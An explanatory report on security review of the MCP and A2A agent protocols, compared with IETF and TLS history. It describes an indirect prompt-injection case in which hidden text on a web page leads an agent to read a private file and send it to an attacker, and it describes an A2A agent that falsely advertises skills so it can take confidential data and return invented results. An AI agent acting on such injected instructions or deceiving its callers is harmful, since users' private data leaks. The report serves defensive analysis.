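# Public security review of open AI agent protocols

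## Agent protocols and the ways a specification can be insecure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as answering questions. These actions include looking things up, changing files, sending messages and handing work to other programs. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how agents exchange messages with tools, data sources or other agents. Two of the best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects one agent to another. Both specifications are open, so anyone can read them and propose fixes. In a public security review, anyone can look for weaknesses in a specification and its implementations, and the findings can lead to changes in the specification.

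The main reason for a common protocol is that it reduces the number of connectors developers must build. Without one, every AI application needs its own connector for every tool, which *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, calls the N × M problem. Ten applications and fifty tools would need 500 connectors. If each application and each tool implements the same protocol once, the number falls to sixty. However, a gap in the shared rules passes to every product that follows them.

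Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit host of open-source projects, in December 2025. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Since August 2026 both protocols have been under the Agentic AI Foundation, which Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes as the Linux Foundation's body for agentic AI. By October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations.

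Adoption figures come from the protocols' own backers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs, the software libraries that implement the protocol for developers. That was four times the level at the start of the year. Automated builds also download these libraries, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people use MCP. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers. A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of supporting organisations, which rose from more than 50 to more than 150 in the protocol's first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support can range from lending a logo to running A2A in production, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built it into their cloud platforms.

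### One tool call in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or coding assistant. The client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a program that offers tools or data. The host creates a separate client for each server. Under the MCP project's published architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should be unable to read all of it or see into other servers.

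Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server has replied with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The host adds these details and the user's question to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in the location. The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The server runs the tool and returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover, and the client passes that line to the model, which writes the answer. If the server needs more information, such as a user name, it returns a result requesting it, and the client repeats the request with that information included.

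The model receives two pieces of outside text, the tool's description and the tool's result. Whoever runs the server controls the description and often the result. This makes the line between client and server a trust boundary, meaning that a component on one side must not rely on the good behaviour of the other. The security rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, fit poorly with this boundary. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs. The rules for clients are mostly recommendations: confirm sensitive operations with the user, show the user a tool's inputs before the call, and check results before they reach the model. A hostile server will ignore its duties, so protection against it depends on the client.

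### Local and remote servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines two standard transports for messages. In the first, called stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange messages over the subprocess's standard input and output, one message per line. These messages need not cross a network. But the server ordinarily runs with the user's permissions, so it can open any file the user can, and anyone who controls the launch command controls which program runs. Researchers and MCP's maintainers have disagreed about who is responsible for securing that command.

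The second transport, Streamable HTTP, suits a server that runs on its own, often on another company's machines, and serves many clients at once. Each client message arrives as an ordinary web request to a single address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires such a server to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website behind a request. The check blocks DNS rebinding, in which a malicious site points its own domain name at the visitor's computer so that the visitor's browser will talk to a server running there. The specification only recommends authenticating callers, so a remote server can accept anonymous calls and still conform, though doing so may be unwise.

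Messages have the same meaning on both transports. A reviewer can therefore study the rules for tool calls once, but has to treat launching local programs and opening network addresses as separate problems.

### One task in A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, illustrates A2A with a planning agent that needs a driving route from an agent it has not contacted before. The planning agent first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed web path that lists the agent's identity, skills, addresses and accepted forms of authentication. It then authenticates using one of those forms and sends a message requesting a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

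The remote agent may reply at once or, for longer work, open a task with an identifier and a state. The task moves from submitted to working, and may pause while the remote agent waits for more input or fresh credentials. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. While the task is open, the client agent can check its state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the remote agent posts them. The remote agent returns the product of the task, here the route, as an artifact.

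The client agent never sees the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A's designers chose this opacity so that companies could cooperate without exposing how their agents work. Lotfi and colleagues also consider it the main difference in trust between A2A and MCP, because an MCP host controls its servers, while an A2A client cannot verify what a remote agent does with the data it receives. The Agent Card adds little assurance, since the remote agent's operator writes it and a cryptographic signature is optional. Remote agents also commonly call their own MCP servers, so a single request can pass through both protocols.

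### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

A normative requirement is a sentence in a specification that binds implementers. Both protocols show how strict each requirement is with keywords from RFC 2119, an internet standards document. MUST allows no exceptions, SHOULD lets an implementer depart from the rule for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY means the behavior is optional.

In a hypothetical example, a specification requires that "a client MUST ask the user before it sends the contents of a local file to a remote server," but a popular client sends files without asking.

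| Wording of the rule | Standing of the client | Where a complaint belongs |
|---|---|---|
| MUST ask | Breaks the standard | With the client's developers, who have a defect to fix |
| SHOULD ask | Ignores advice, and may have a defensible reason | With the client's developers, who can decline |
| MAY ask | Conforms | With the specification's maintainers, if the choice is unsafe |
| No rule at all | Conforms | With the specification's maintainers |

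The file leaves the machine in every row. The grade determines whether anyone is obliged to do something about it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, use much the same scheme for the failures they find in five agent protocols. They count a failure as a protocol violation only if it breaks a MUST requirement, and they record a missed SHOULD as a recommendation gap.

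In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whether hosts are required to get user consent before a tool call depends on how a keyword is written. The current page on tools states that there SHOULD always be a person able to refuse a tool call. The draft overview of the specification contains a stronger sentence, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but its "must" is in lower case, and the same document makes keywords binding only when they are in capitals. A developer could easily mistake the sentence for a binding requirement, and a developer who skipped the consent prompt could correctly reply that it isn't one.

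The maintainers do have a reason for restraint, because according to the overview MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A protocol governs messages between programs, and no message can prove that a person read a dialogue box before clicking. Some agents also run overnight with nobody there to ask. Still, many standards contain duties that no message can enforce, and a capitalised MUST would at least give reviewers a rule to hold a host to.

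### Where security can fail

A specification flaw is a weakness that remains when every party follows the specification. Lotfi and colleagues report eleven in A2A, assuming that every party obeys every MUST and SHOULD and enables every optional safeguard. One follows directly from the Agent Card, in which an agent can advertise skills it does not have. The agent can then receive confidential data along with the task and return an invented result, all without breaking a rule. Patching a single product does not fix such a flaw, because the maintainers have to change the specification and every implementation then has to be updated.

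An implementation bug is a flaw in one piece of software that the specification neither requires nor justifies. MCP servers have had familiar bugs such as command injection, where a program inserts outside text into a system command and so lets an attacker run their own commands. The server's developers can fix such a bug without anyone else's agreement.

Deployment is the work of whoever installs and configures the software. One of the sample A2A servers in Ghumare's guide starts with authentication turned off, which is reasonable for a first experiment on a laptop. An operator who used the same setting on a public server would leave it open to anyone, even though the protocol and the SDK had both worked as intended.

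A composition failure arises only when someone combines components or protocols that are each sound on their own. For example, MCP recommends that tool names be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and a client that does not tell them apart can send a private query to the wrong company. The specification recommends, but does not require, a remedy such as a prefix for each server. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) measure the risk of such wrong-provider calls under several ways of choosing between servers.

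The boundaries between these categories are debatable. When a remote MCP server accepts anonymous calls, the fault could lie with the operator who left authentication off, the developer who made that the default, or the specification's maintainers, who used SHOULD to recommend authentication without requiring it.

### The web page and the private file

The clearest example of a composition failure comes from Snyk Labs, a security research group, and Zheng and colleagues build their analysis on it. A host is connected to two MCP servers. One fetches web pages, and the other converts files, including those on the user's machine, into plain formatted text. The user asks for a summary of a web page.

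An attacker wrote that page and hid instructions in it. The first server fetches the page, as it should, and the hidden text enters the model's context next to the user's request. The model cannot reliably tell them apart, so it acts on both. It calls the second server to read a private file, then calls the first server again to send the file's contents to an address the attacker controls. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection.

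Every message in this chain is well formed. The first server is supposed to fetch pages and the second is supposed to read files, so a tester who examined either one alone could pass it. Ordinary hardening, such as restricting the second server to one folder, limits what the attacker can get, but the page can still cause files in that folder to be sent to the attacker.

Responsibility is divided in the same way. Zheng and colleagues assign network access to the first server, file conversion to the second, tool selection to the host, and consent, perhaps, to the user interface. None of the four alone is responsible for the missing rule that text from the web must not authorise reading a local file and sending it elsewhere.

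The host is the natural place to control this attack, because only the host sees the whole sequence of calls. MCP's architecture document also gives it control of interactions between servers and makes it the enforcer of security boundaries. A careful host could stop the attack by asking the user before the file is read or before anything is sent out. But the architecture document states a design principle without specifying which flows a host must block, and the confirmation prompts that might catch this attack are recommended (SHOULD) rather than required. No one yet has a duty to put the control in the host, and what that duty would require is undefined. A strict rule would also be hard to write, since users sometimes want an agent to read instructions on a web page and then change local files accordingly.

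### The protocol and its delivery

Public security review requires a published specification, software that outsiders are allowed to test, and a way to report findings to people who can change the specification. Even with all three in place, a composition failure can be hard to report because the person who finds it may have no obvious maintainer to contact.

Reviewing a protocol also doesn't establish whether the text and software people receive are the ones reviewers examined. Most developers install an SDK rather than build an MCP client from the specification, and with each of those 400 million monthly downloads, they trust that the package matches its public source code. An intruder who took over a maintainer's account could add a weakness to the package, or to the specification itself, even if the protocol's design had no flaws. An honest process can also deliver a flawed specification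 to everyone. Reviewers can assess the protocol by reading its rules and testing what they permit, but to check the delivery they need records of who approved each change, who built each package and from which source.

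## How open review hardened internet protocols, and where it failed

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has reviewed protocols in public since the 1980s. MCP and A2A did not come from the IETF, whose own work on agents is recent, but they depend on the same kind of outside criticism. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, is the best-documented example of how well that criticism has worked for older protocols.

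### From draft to standard

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may write and post. A draft expires after six months unless its editors post a new version. If a working group adopts the draft, discussion moves to the group's mailing list, which anyone can join and whose archive is public. The group decides by "rough consensus" rather than by vote, which means its chairs judge whether it has dealt with the serious objections, even if some members remain unhappy.

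Once the draft seems finished, the chairs issue a working group last call, a final request for objections. The whole IETF then gets a last call, normally for two weeks. Specialist teams also send written reviews. One of these teams is the Security Directorate, whose volunteers read drafts from outside their own fields. Finally, the area directors, the senior managers of the IETF's technical work, ballot on the document, and any one of them can hold it until the editors resolve a stated problem. After that it becomes an RFC, a numbered text that never changes, so corrections appear as errata or in a new RFC.

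Every RFC must have a section on security. RFC 3552, a guide from 2003, explains what belongs in it, because many earlier sections had been weak. The section must state which attacks are out of scope and why, which the protocol prevents, and which still work against it. It must cover at least eavesdropping, attackers who sit between the two parties, and messages that are replayed, inserted, deleted or altered. The guide also gives reviewers a shared model of the attacker, who is assumed to control the network almost completely but not to have broken into the computers at either end.

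The rule ensures that someone asks the question, but the answer can still be poor. According to van der Merwe's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), the TLS 1.0 standard covered one serious attack in a two-paragraph note. Variants of that attack still worked nearly twenty years later.

### Release, break, patch

Netscape released SSL, the ancestor of TLS, in 1995. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. In a comparison included in the thesis, van der Merwe and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson describe the process behind these versions as reactive. The working group released a version, researchers broke it, and the group patched it or changed the next version.

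The attack in the two-paragraph note came from Daniel Bleichenbacher in 1998. In one mode of SSL and early TLS, the client chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. The server decrypted the message and returned a distinctive error if the result had the wrong format. An attacker who had recorded someone else's encrypted secret could send the server thousands of altered copies and learn a little from each answer, until only one value was possible. That value gave the attacker the keys to the recorded connection.

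TLS 1.0 kept the vulnerable format but had servers hide the error by continuing with a random secret. A safer format existed, but the later versions did not adopt it either, because they had to work with older software. Researchers then found other signals, such as differences in timing, that revealed the same information as the error. DROWN, a 2016 variant, attacked modern TLS connections through servers that still accepted SSL version 2. The IETF had retired that version in 2011, yet about 3.5% of roughly 150,000 surveyed servers supported it in February 2018.

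The TLS renegotiation attack of 2009 exploited the lack of any link between two handshakes, the exchanges in which client and server agree on keys. TLS let the parties run a second handshake inside an existing connection, for example so the server could ask the client for a certificate. An attacker could open a connection to a server, send the beginning of a request, and then pass a victim's handshake through as if it were the second one. The server treated the attacker's text and the victim's text as one message from the victim.

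The working group responded with a mandatory extension that bound the two handshakes together. In 2014 the Triple Handshake attack got around it by combining renegotiation with resumption, a shortcut for parties that have connected before. Both attacks exploited interactions between handshakes, and van der Merwe notes that no analysis before 2014 had fully considered these.

The group had reasons to work this way. The tools for analysing protocols were immature, few academics took part in standardisation, and until about 2009 the known attacks seemed impractical. But people who built and ran TLS tended to wait for a working attack before they dropped a weak component. Researchers had known for more than fifteen years that the output of the cipher RC4 was slightly predictable. An attack published in 2013 could use this to recover a login cookie, but it needed about 17 billion encryptions of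 the same cookie and some 2,000 hours. In February 2015, 74.5% of surveyed sites still accepted RC4. Van der Merwe and her colleagues, who said they aimed to make RC4 indefensible, then showed that about 67 million encryptions could be enough to recover a password. The IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS that March.

This arrangement also influenced what researchers worked on, because they gained the most from publishing a dramatic attack on a protocol that millions of people already used. Those people stayed exposed until a patch reached them.

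### TLS 1.3 and analysis before release

The working group began TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and asked researchers to attack the drafts. *It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper on formal specifications, reports that the group went through 28 drafts before the design was final. The early drafts removed compression, renegotiation, RC4 and the key exchange that Bleichenbacher had attacked. The group also separated the keys that protect the handshake from those that protect the data, which made the protocol easier to analyse.

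Some researchers contributed designs as well as criticism. The seventh draft took much of its cryptographic core from OPTLS, a protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had published with a security analysis. OPTLS assumed a kind of server certificate that hardly anyone used, so the group adapted it to ordinary certificates. With that change, an attacker who gained access to a server's signing function once could have impersonated the server for a long time. The group fixed this by requiring a fresh signature in every handshake, which made handshakes somewhat slower. In February 2016, the working group, researchers and companies met at a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?" to examine the latest draft.

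Paterson and van der Merwe call this process proactive, and argue that better tools, the fear of practical attacks and a closer relationship with researchers made it possible. Their comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from early analysis, because TLS 1.3 also dropped many old features, which would have made it stronger even without that analysis. Both also studied TLS professionally and had an interest in the new process succeeding. Specific flaws that reviewers caught before any finished product contained them are better evidence.

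### The Tamarin analysis

Tamarin is a program for checking security protocols. The analyst writes rules for what each party sends and remembers, describes an attacker who can read, block, redirect and build messages but cannot break the encryption, and states a security property. Tamarin then searches for a sequence of steps that violates the property, or for a proof that none exists, however many connections run at once. The search may not finish. This approach is called symbolic analysis because it assumes the encryption is perfect and examines only how the messages fit together.

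Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled the protocol's tenth draft, including the full handshake, the resumption shortcut and a mode in which the client sends data immediately. They stated that the client must know which server it has reached, that the server must know the client if the client also authenticates, that session keys must stay secret, and that nobody can alter the handshake unnoticed. The secrecy property means that if a client completes a handshake with an honest server, an attacker never learns the session key, even by stealing the server's long-term key afterwards.

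The tenth draft met all of these goals. Tamarin could not find the proofs unaided, so the researchers inspected partial proofs and supplied intermediate steps by hand. *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, their annotated copy of the specification, shows that their model omits the protocol's error messages and represents data encryption only coarsely.

They then added a feature that the working group was planning but had not yet put in the draft. It let a server ask for the client's certificate later, after the handshake. With this feature in the model, Tamarin found an attack in which an attacker, Charlie, passes himself off as a client, Alice, to a server, Bob:

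1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie separately connects to Bob. Each pair stores a shared key for resuming the connection later. Alice's key with Charlie differs from Charlie's key with Bob.
2. Alice resumes her connection to Charlie. Charlie resumes his connection to Bob at the same time, and copies the random numbers from each connection into the other. The two handshakes now look the same except for their closing "Finished" messages, which depend on the different keys.
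3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a certificate, and Bob asks him to prove his identity. Charlie passes the request on to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash, a short fingerprint, of her handshake with Charlie. The hash leaves out the Finished messages, so it also matches Charlie's handshake with Bob. Charlie forwards the signature, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

The researchers described the attack in *Revision 10* (2015), a message sent to the open TLS mailing list on 31 October. The eleventh draft made the client sign a record that includes the Finished message. Charlie would then have to make the Finished messages match on both sides, which the different keys prevent. Someone had already proposed this change, but the group had not known that the security of client authentication depended on it. One person replied on the list that the result confirmed the need for the change, and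 Cremers and colleagues later showed this reply in their slides.

Another team examined the same tenth draft with a different method and found it secure. That team did not report this attack, probably because the draft did not yet officially include the late request for a certificate. So finding the attack depended on someone deciding to model a feature that was still only planned.

A proof of one draft also did not carry over to the next. Van der Merwe describes analyses that went out of date within a few months because the group changed the protocol so much. Cremers and colleagues re-examined the late certificate request in the eighteenth draft and found that a client had no way to determine whether the server had accepted its authentication, even after the two exchanged more messages. They asked the group to ensure that client and server agreed on this, so that applications would not rely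 on a wrong authentication status.

Sometimes the group responded to a finding with a warning. Another analysis of the eighteenth draft showed how an attacker could replay an authenticated client's early data, which the client sends before the handshake finishes. TLS 1.3 had never guaranteed protection against such replays, because early data saves time by skipping a round trip. The group added a warning to the draft, and application developers have to make sure that receiving the same early request twice does no harm.

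### An attack the proofs missed

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. In March 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published Selfie, an attack on connections that use a pre-shared key. In this mode, as *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* explains, the parties authenticate each other with a secret they already share. Selfie does not affect ordinary browsing, which relies on certificates.

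Suppose two computers, Alice and Bob, share a key, and either can start a connection to the other. When Alice tries to connect to Bob, an attacker intercepts her first message and sends it back to her as a new connection request. Alice's server software has the right key, so it answers correctly, and the attacker relays the answer to her client software. Every check succeeds, and the client software treats the connection as one to Bob, although it has reached Alice's own server software. The attacker never learns the key and cannot read the traffic. But if the two computers keep backups for each other, Alice could delete a file after mistakenly confirming that Bob has a copy.

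The existing proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed that each pre-shared key belonged to one client and one server with fixed roles, which the standard did not require. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, and proposed adding the missing assumption to the security model. In 2022 the IETF published guidance that limits each such key to one client and one server with fixed roles.

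TLS 1.3 had received more formal analysis than almost any earlier protocol, and several teams had worked independently, but they could still share an assumption. At that stage, an outsider who asks whether deployed systems meet the conditions of a proof may find more than another team proving the same theorem.

### How the TLS group arranges formal analysis now

During the development of TLS 1.3, analysis depended largely on which researchers took an interest. The IETF TLS Working Group now has a standing panel, the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), whose members are chosen by the group's chairs. According to *tls-fatt*, the group's description of the process, the chairs decide whether the panel should look at a draft when the group adopts it. They would normally send the panel a change to the way TLS derives keys, but not a change to the format of a debugging file.

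The panel usually has a month to say what analysis the draft needs. It can say that none is needed, or recommend updating an existing proof on paper or building a model with a particular tool. It does not have to do this work itself. If an analysis exists by the working group last call, the panel assesses whether the draft meets its security claims. The working group may reject the panel's advice, and the draft can proceed if the panel does not answer in reasonable time.

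The editors of a draft on refreshing session keys revised it to address a threat that the panel had identified. In March 2026 the chairs indicated that another draft, which adds password-based login to TLS, would probably need results from a formal analysis before last call, according to the IETF TLS Working Group's *IETF 125 TLS WG Monday session*. So the group can make an analysis a condition in practice, even though the panel's advice is not binding.

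The panel publishes its conclusions but deliberates in private, which is unusual in a body that does most of its work on archived mailing lists. Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, objects that a draft's editors can speak to the panel while the volunteers who analyse the draft cannot. Sardar, who does such analyses, reports that the password draft seemed ready for last call before anyone had announced a contact person from the panel. He proposes a public list for these conversations. He also asks editors to supply a threat model, the intended security goals and a diagram of the protocol, because analysts need written goals to check the protocol against.

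The sharpest dispute has been over ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. A draft would let TLS use it alone, but many participants prefer a hybrid that combines it with an older method based on elliptic curves. The chairs did not send the draft to the panel. One chair, Salowey (2026), explained in *Clarification on the FATT Process* that ML-KEM fits into an existing slot in TLS without changing the protocol, and that the panel does not judge individual algorithms. He conceded that the process required the chairs to announce this decision to the group and that they had failed to do so. By Sardar's count, about 25 members opposed the draft at its last call.

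Kobeissi (2026), an outside researcher, then did the work anyway, using symbolic analysis in *FATT Chance* to compare the two options. The analysis supported the hybrid, which stays secure as long as either of its parts is unbroken, while the other option depends on ML-KEM alone. In a message to the list, Kobeissi added that someone who breaks the only key exchange in use could also forge the server's proof of identity, unless the parties share another secret.

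This clarified the dispute but did not end it. In June 2026 Sardar welcomed the result but also quoted an objection from the list that an attacker with a powerful quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve part, so against that attacker the hybrid also depends on ML-KEM alone. Sardar replied that people still dispute how many elliptic-curve keys such a computer could break. The chairs' position is reasonable if the panel exists only to examine changes in protocol structure. But the analysis produced a statement precise enough for the draft's security section, and a review at the start might have produced it months earlier.

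### Four failures outside the TLS story

Open review has had other failures, and more of the same review would not have fixed all of them. Three of the four cases below come from bodies other than the IETF, and the fourth comes from software that implements an IETF protocol.

**WEP and late scrutiny.** The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) in its first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. WEP encrypted each packet by combining it with a stream of apparently random bits. The stream depended on a secret key and a 24-bit number that was meant to change with every packet. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy network ran out within hours and began to repeat them. If the numbers were chosen at random, a repeat became more likely than not after about 5,000 packets. Two packets encrypted with the same stream reveal the difference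 between their contents, so anyone who has both and knows the contents of one can read the other.

WEP also protected packets against alteration with a checksum designed to catch accidental errors. An attacker could flip chosen bits in an encrypted packet and correct the checksum without knowing the key. Cryptographers would have recognised both mistakes, but few examined the design before it shipped. The IEEE opened its process to those who attended its meetings, and charged for the finished standard. Detailed public criticism came in 2000 and 2001, when WEP was already in many devices. A practical method of recovering the key followed in 2001. The industry needed an interim replacement that would run on old hardware, and the IEEE did not finish the full replacement until 2004.

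**Dual EC DRBG and warnings without consequences.** In this case, experts reviewed the design early enough. Dual EC DRBG, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2006, generates the random numbers from which software makes keys. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but very hard to recover the number from the result. If the generator's secret state is *s*, it outputs most of the first coordinate of *s*Q, and its next state is the first coordinate of *s*P.

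Whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = *d*Q for some secret number *d*. That person could take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recover *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P and reveals the generator's next state and all its later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this publicly in August 2007. They did not claim that anyone had such a number, and nobody could prove from the published points that someone did. The standard did not explain how its writers had chosen the points.

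NIST left the method in place. It was slower than the alternatives, and many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it, but RSA Security had made it the default in a widely sold software library. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness. An outside panel later told NIST that it had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

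The IETF was also connected to this episode through a TLS draft from 2008 and 2009. The draft's extension would have exposed more of the Dual EC generator's output, reducing the computation needed for the attack. In slides critical of standards bodies, the security researcher Peter Gutmann says that the draft enabled the Dual EC backdoor in TLS. That overstates its role, because the attack could work without the extension and the draft never became an RFC. Public review had found the weakness in Dual EC itself within about a year, but NIST had no obligation to answer the criticism and was the only body that could withdraw the standard.

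In 2012 the IETF published an extension that lets one side of a TLS connection test whether the other is still there. The sender transmits some data and states its length, and the receiver returns the same data. OpenSSL's code did not check the stated length against the data it had received. This bug, known as Heartbleed, let an attacker send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. The attack ordinarily left no trace in the server's logs.

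The specification required the receiver to discard any message whose stated length was too large, so Heartbleed was an implementation bug that analysis of the protocol could not have found. The faulty code was public for more than two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the bug and the OpenSSL project released a fix in April 2014. The fix could only prevent further leaks, so operators also had to replace keys that might already have leaked. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but the project had very little money and only one person working on it full time, and almost nobody had the job of reading its code. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for essential open-source projects.

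WPA2, the successor to WEP, uses four messages to establish a fresh key between a device and a Wi-Fi access point. A research group at Stanford proved this exchange secure in 2005. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, a key reinstallation attack that works against WPA2 without contradicting the proof.

When the device receives the third message, it installs the new key and sends the fourth. If the access point does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. A device that followed the standard would then install the same key a second time and reset its packet counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message. Since the key and the counter together determine the encryption stream, the device would reuse earlier streams, which is the same basic weakness that WEP had.

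The proof showed that the key stays secret and that both parties know whom they are talking to, and both remained true during the attack. The proof did not cover when a device installs the key or what happens to the counter. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main form of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, which violated the standard. KRACK was therefore a flaw in the specification, though a patch that stopped devices from reinstalling a key was enough to fix existing ones. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a model of WPA2 that included the counters and was detailed enough to detect KRACK. They proved that the patched protocol met its security goals.

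### How far the comparison holds for agent protocols

Agent protocols have the same maintenance problem that kept RC4 and SSL version 2 in use. While a protocol change spreads through SDKs, hosts and servers, old and new versions have to work together, so everyone has a reason to keep accepting the old behaviour. A bug in one SDK also ends up in many products, as a bug in OpenSSL does.

The methods that worked for TLS also suit parts of these protocols. A client must be able to identify the server it is talking to, an access token should work only where its issuer intended, and nobody should be able to replay a request. Analysts know how to state these goals and can test the protocols against old attacks, such as OAuth's mix-up attack, in which a client sends a code issued by one login service to another.

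The comparison is weaker where a language model decides what to do. RFC 3552 describes an attacker who controls the network but has not compromised the computers at each end. In the case of the web page and the private file, the attacker neither interferes with the network nor breaks into the host. The host fetches the attacker's page over an encrypted connection, and TLS ensures that the hidden instructions arrive unaltered.

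The secrecy goal for TLS refers only to things that the protocol defines, such as keys and completed handshakes. A similar goal for an agent might be that the host sends a local file to a remote server only if the user has asked it to. Tamarin could represent the sending as a message, but whether the user asked for it is harder to represent. If a user writes "follow the setup steps on this page", and one step is to upload a configuration file, people could reasonably disagree about whether the user asked for the upload. The language model's answer may also change with the wording of the page.

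An analyst can substitute a mechanical rule, such as requiring the user to press a button before any file leaves the machine once outside text has entered the context. Tools could check that rule, but a tired user might approve everything. A proof that the user pressed the button would then have the same weakness as the 2005 proof of WPA2, because it would be correct without establishing that the system is safe.

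MCP also changes faster than TLS. TLS 1.3 took more than four years to go from first draft to publication, and its analysts still struggled to keep up. The IETF did not publish a revised text until July 2026 (*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). MCP had at least five dated versions in its first two years. Quick revision lets maintainers fix a bad rule before too many products depend on it, but an analysis that takes six months may describe a version that developers have already begun to abandon.

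## How a change to an agent protocol is proposed, reviewed and released

Anyone can suggest a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but eight maintainers decide what enters the specification. Small corrections go to the project's GitHub repository as pull requests, sets of edits that other people can inspect before a maintainer merges them. A substantial change needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes the change and the reasons for it. MCP's *SEP Guidelines* require one for any new or altered feature, any change that breaks existing software, and controversial matters such as how authorisation works.

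The procedure is young and still changing. Until November 2025, authors wrote SEPs as GitHub issues. *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025) replaced these with files in the specification repository, so that the history of each proposal stays public. All eight maintainers eligible at the time approved the new workflow within eight days. In autumn 2026, the project added recorded votes, a six-monthly release calendar and a stricter rule on sponsorship.

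### Finding a sponsor

Suppose a researcher wants to stop the attack in which a web page makes an agent send out a private file. She proposes that a client MUST ask the user before sending the contents of a local file to a remote server. Before formal review, she needs a sponsor, normally a working group (a team of contributors responsible for one area of the protocol).

She would first compare her idea with the project's roadmap, because proposals outside its priorities wait longer and are held to a higher standard. She would then take it to the working group's channel on Discord, a chat service, or to one of its calls. Under Model Context Protocol's rules for groups, someone announces a proposed decision and gives people at least five days to respond on minor matters, or at least ten on significant ones. Silence counts as consent. A formal member of the group can block the decision with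 a written objection, which must offer an alternative or explain what would resolve it. The group then votes. If the vote doesn't settle the matter, the group's lead takes it to the Core Maintainers, who run the whole project.

It isn't obvious which group should sponsor her proposal. Under Model Context Protocol's charter, security topics go first to the Security Interest Group, and anyone can join its channel or add a topic to its monthly call. The group vets the idea and passes it to the team responsible for the subject, but it cannot sponsor a proposal, and its conclusions aren't binding. The best sponsor is probably the Interceptors Working Group, which deals with components that inspect and block messages in transit. If that group declined, the Security Interest Group could help her start a new working group. This would need the backing of two Core Maintainers or one of the two Lead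 Maintainers, who have the final say in the project. The Core Maintainers can also sponsor a proposal directly, though the guidelines describe this as an exception, mostly for their own ideas.

Meanwhile she can develop the text in public as a draft pull request. If she doesn't belong to the project's GitHub organisation, she has to ask a working group's lead or her sponsor to open it. A draft without a sponsor has no formal status, and after 180 days the Core Maintainers mark it dormant and close it. This isn't a rejection, and she can revive the draft by finding a sponsor.

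### Prototype, security statement and vote

Once a group agrees, it names one person to act as sponsor on its behalf. The sponsor reviews the proposal, asks for changes and controls its official status, which the author may not edit.

The proposal must come with code that reviewers can run. The code need not be fit for production, but pseudocode is not enough. For the consent rule, the researcher might modify a client so that it pauses whenever a call to a remote server contains text from a local file. While writing that code, she would quickly find that her one-sentence rule leaves open whether sending a model's summary of the file counts as sending its contents.

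Every proposal must include a section on security implications, even if the author believes there are none. The guidelines do not require anyone with security training to write or check this section, and they do not list attacks it must cover, as RFC 3552 does for internet standards. The author must also record the alternatives considered and the objections raised, and explain how existing software would migrate if the change breaks it.

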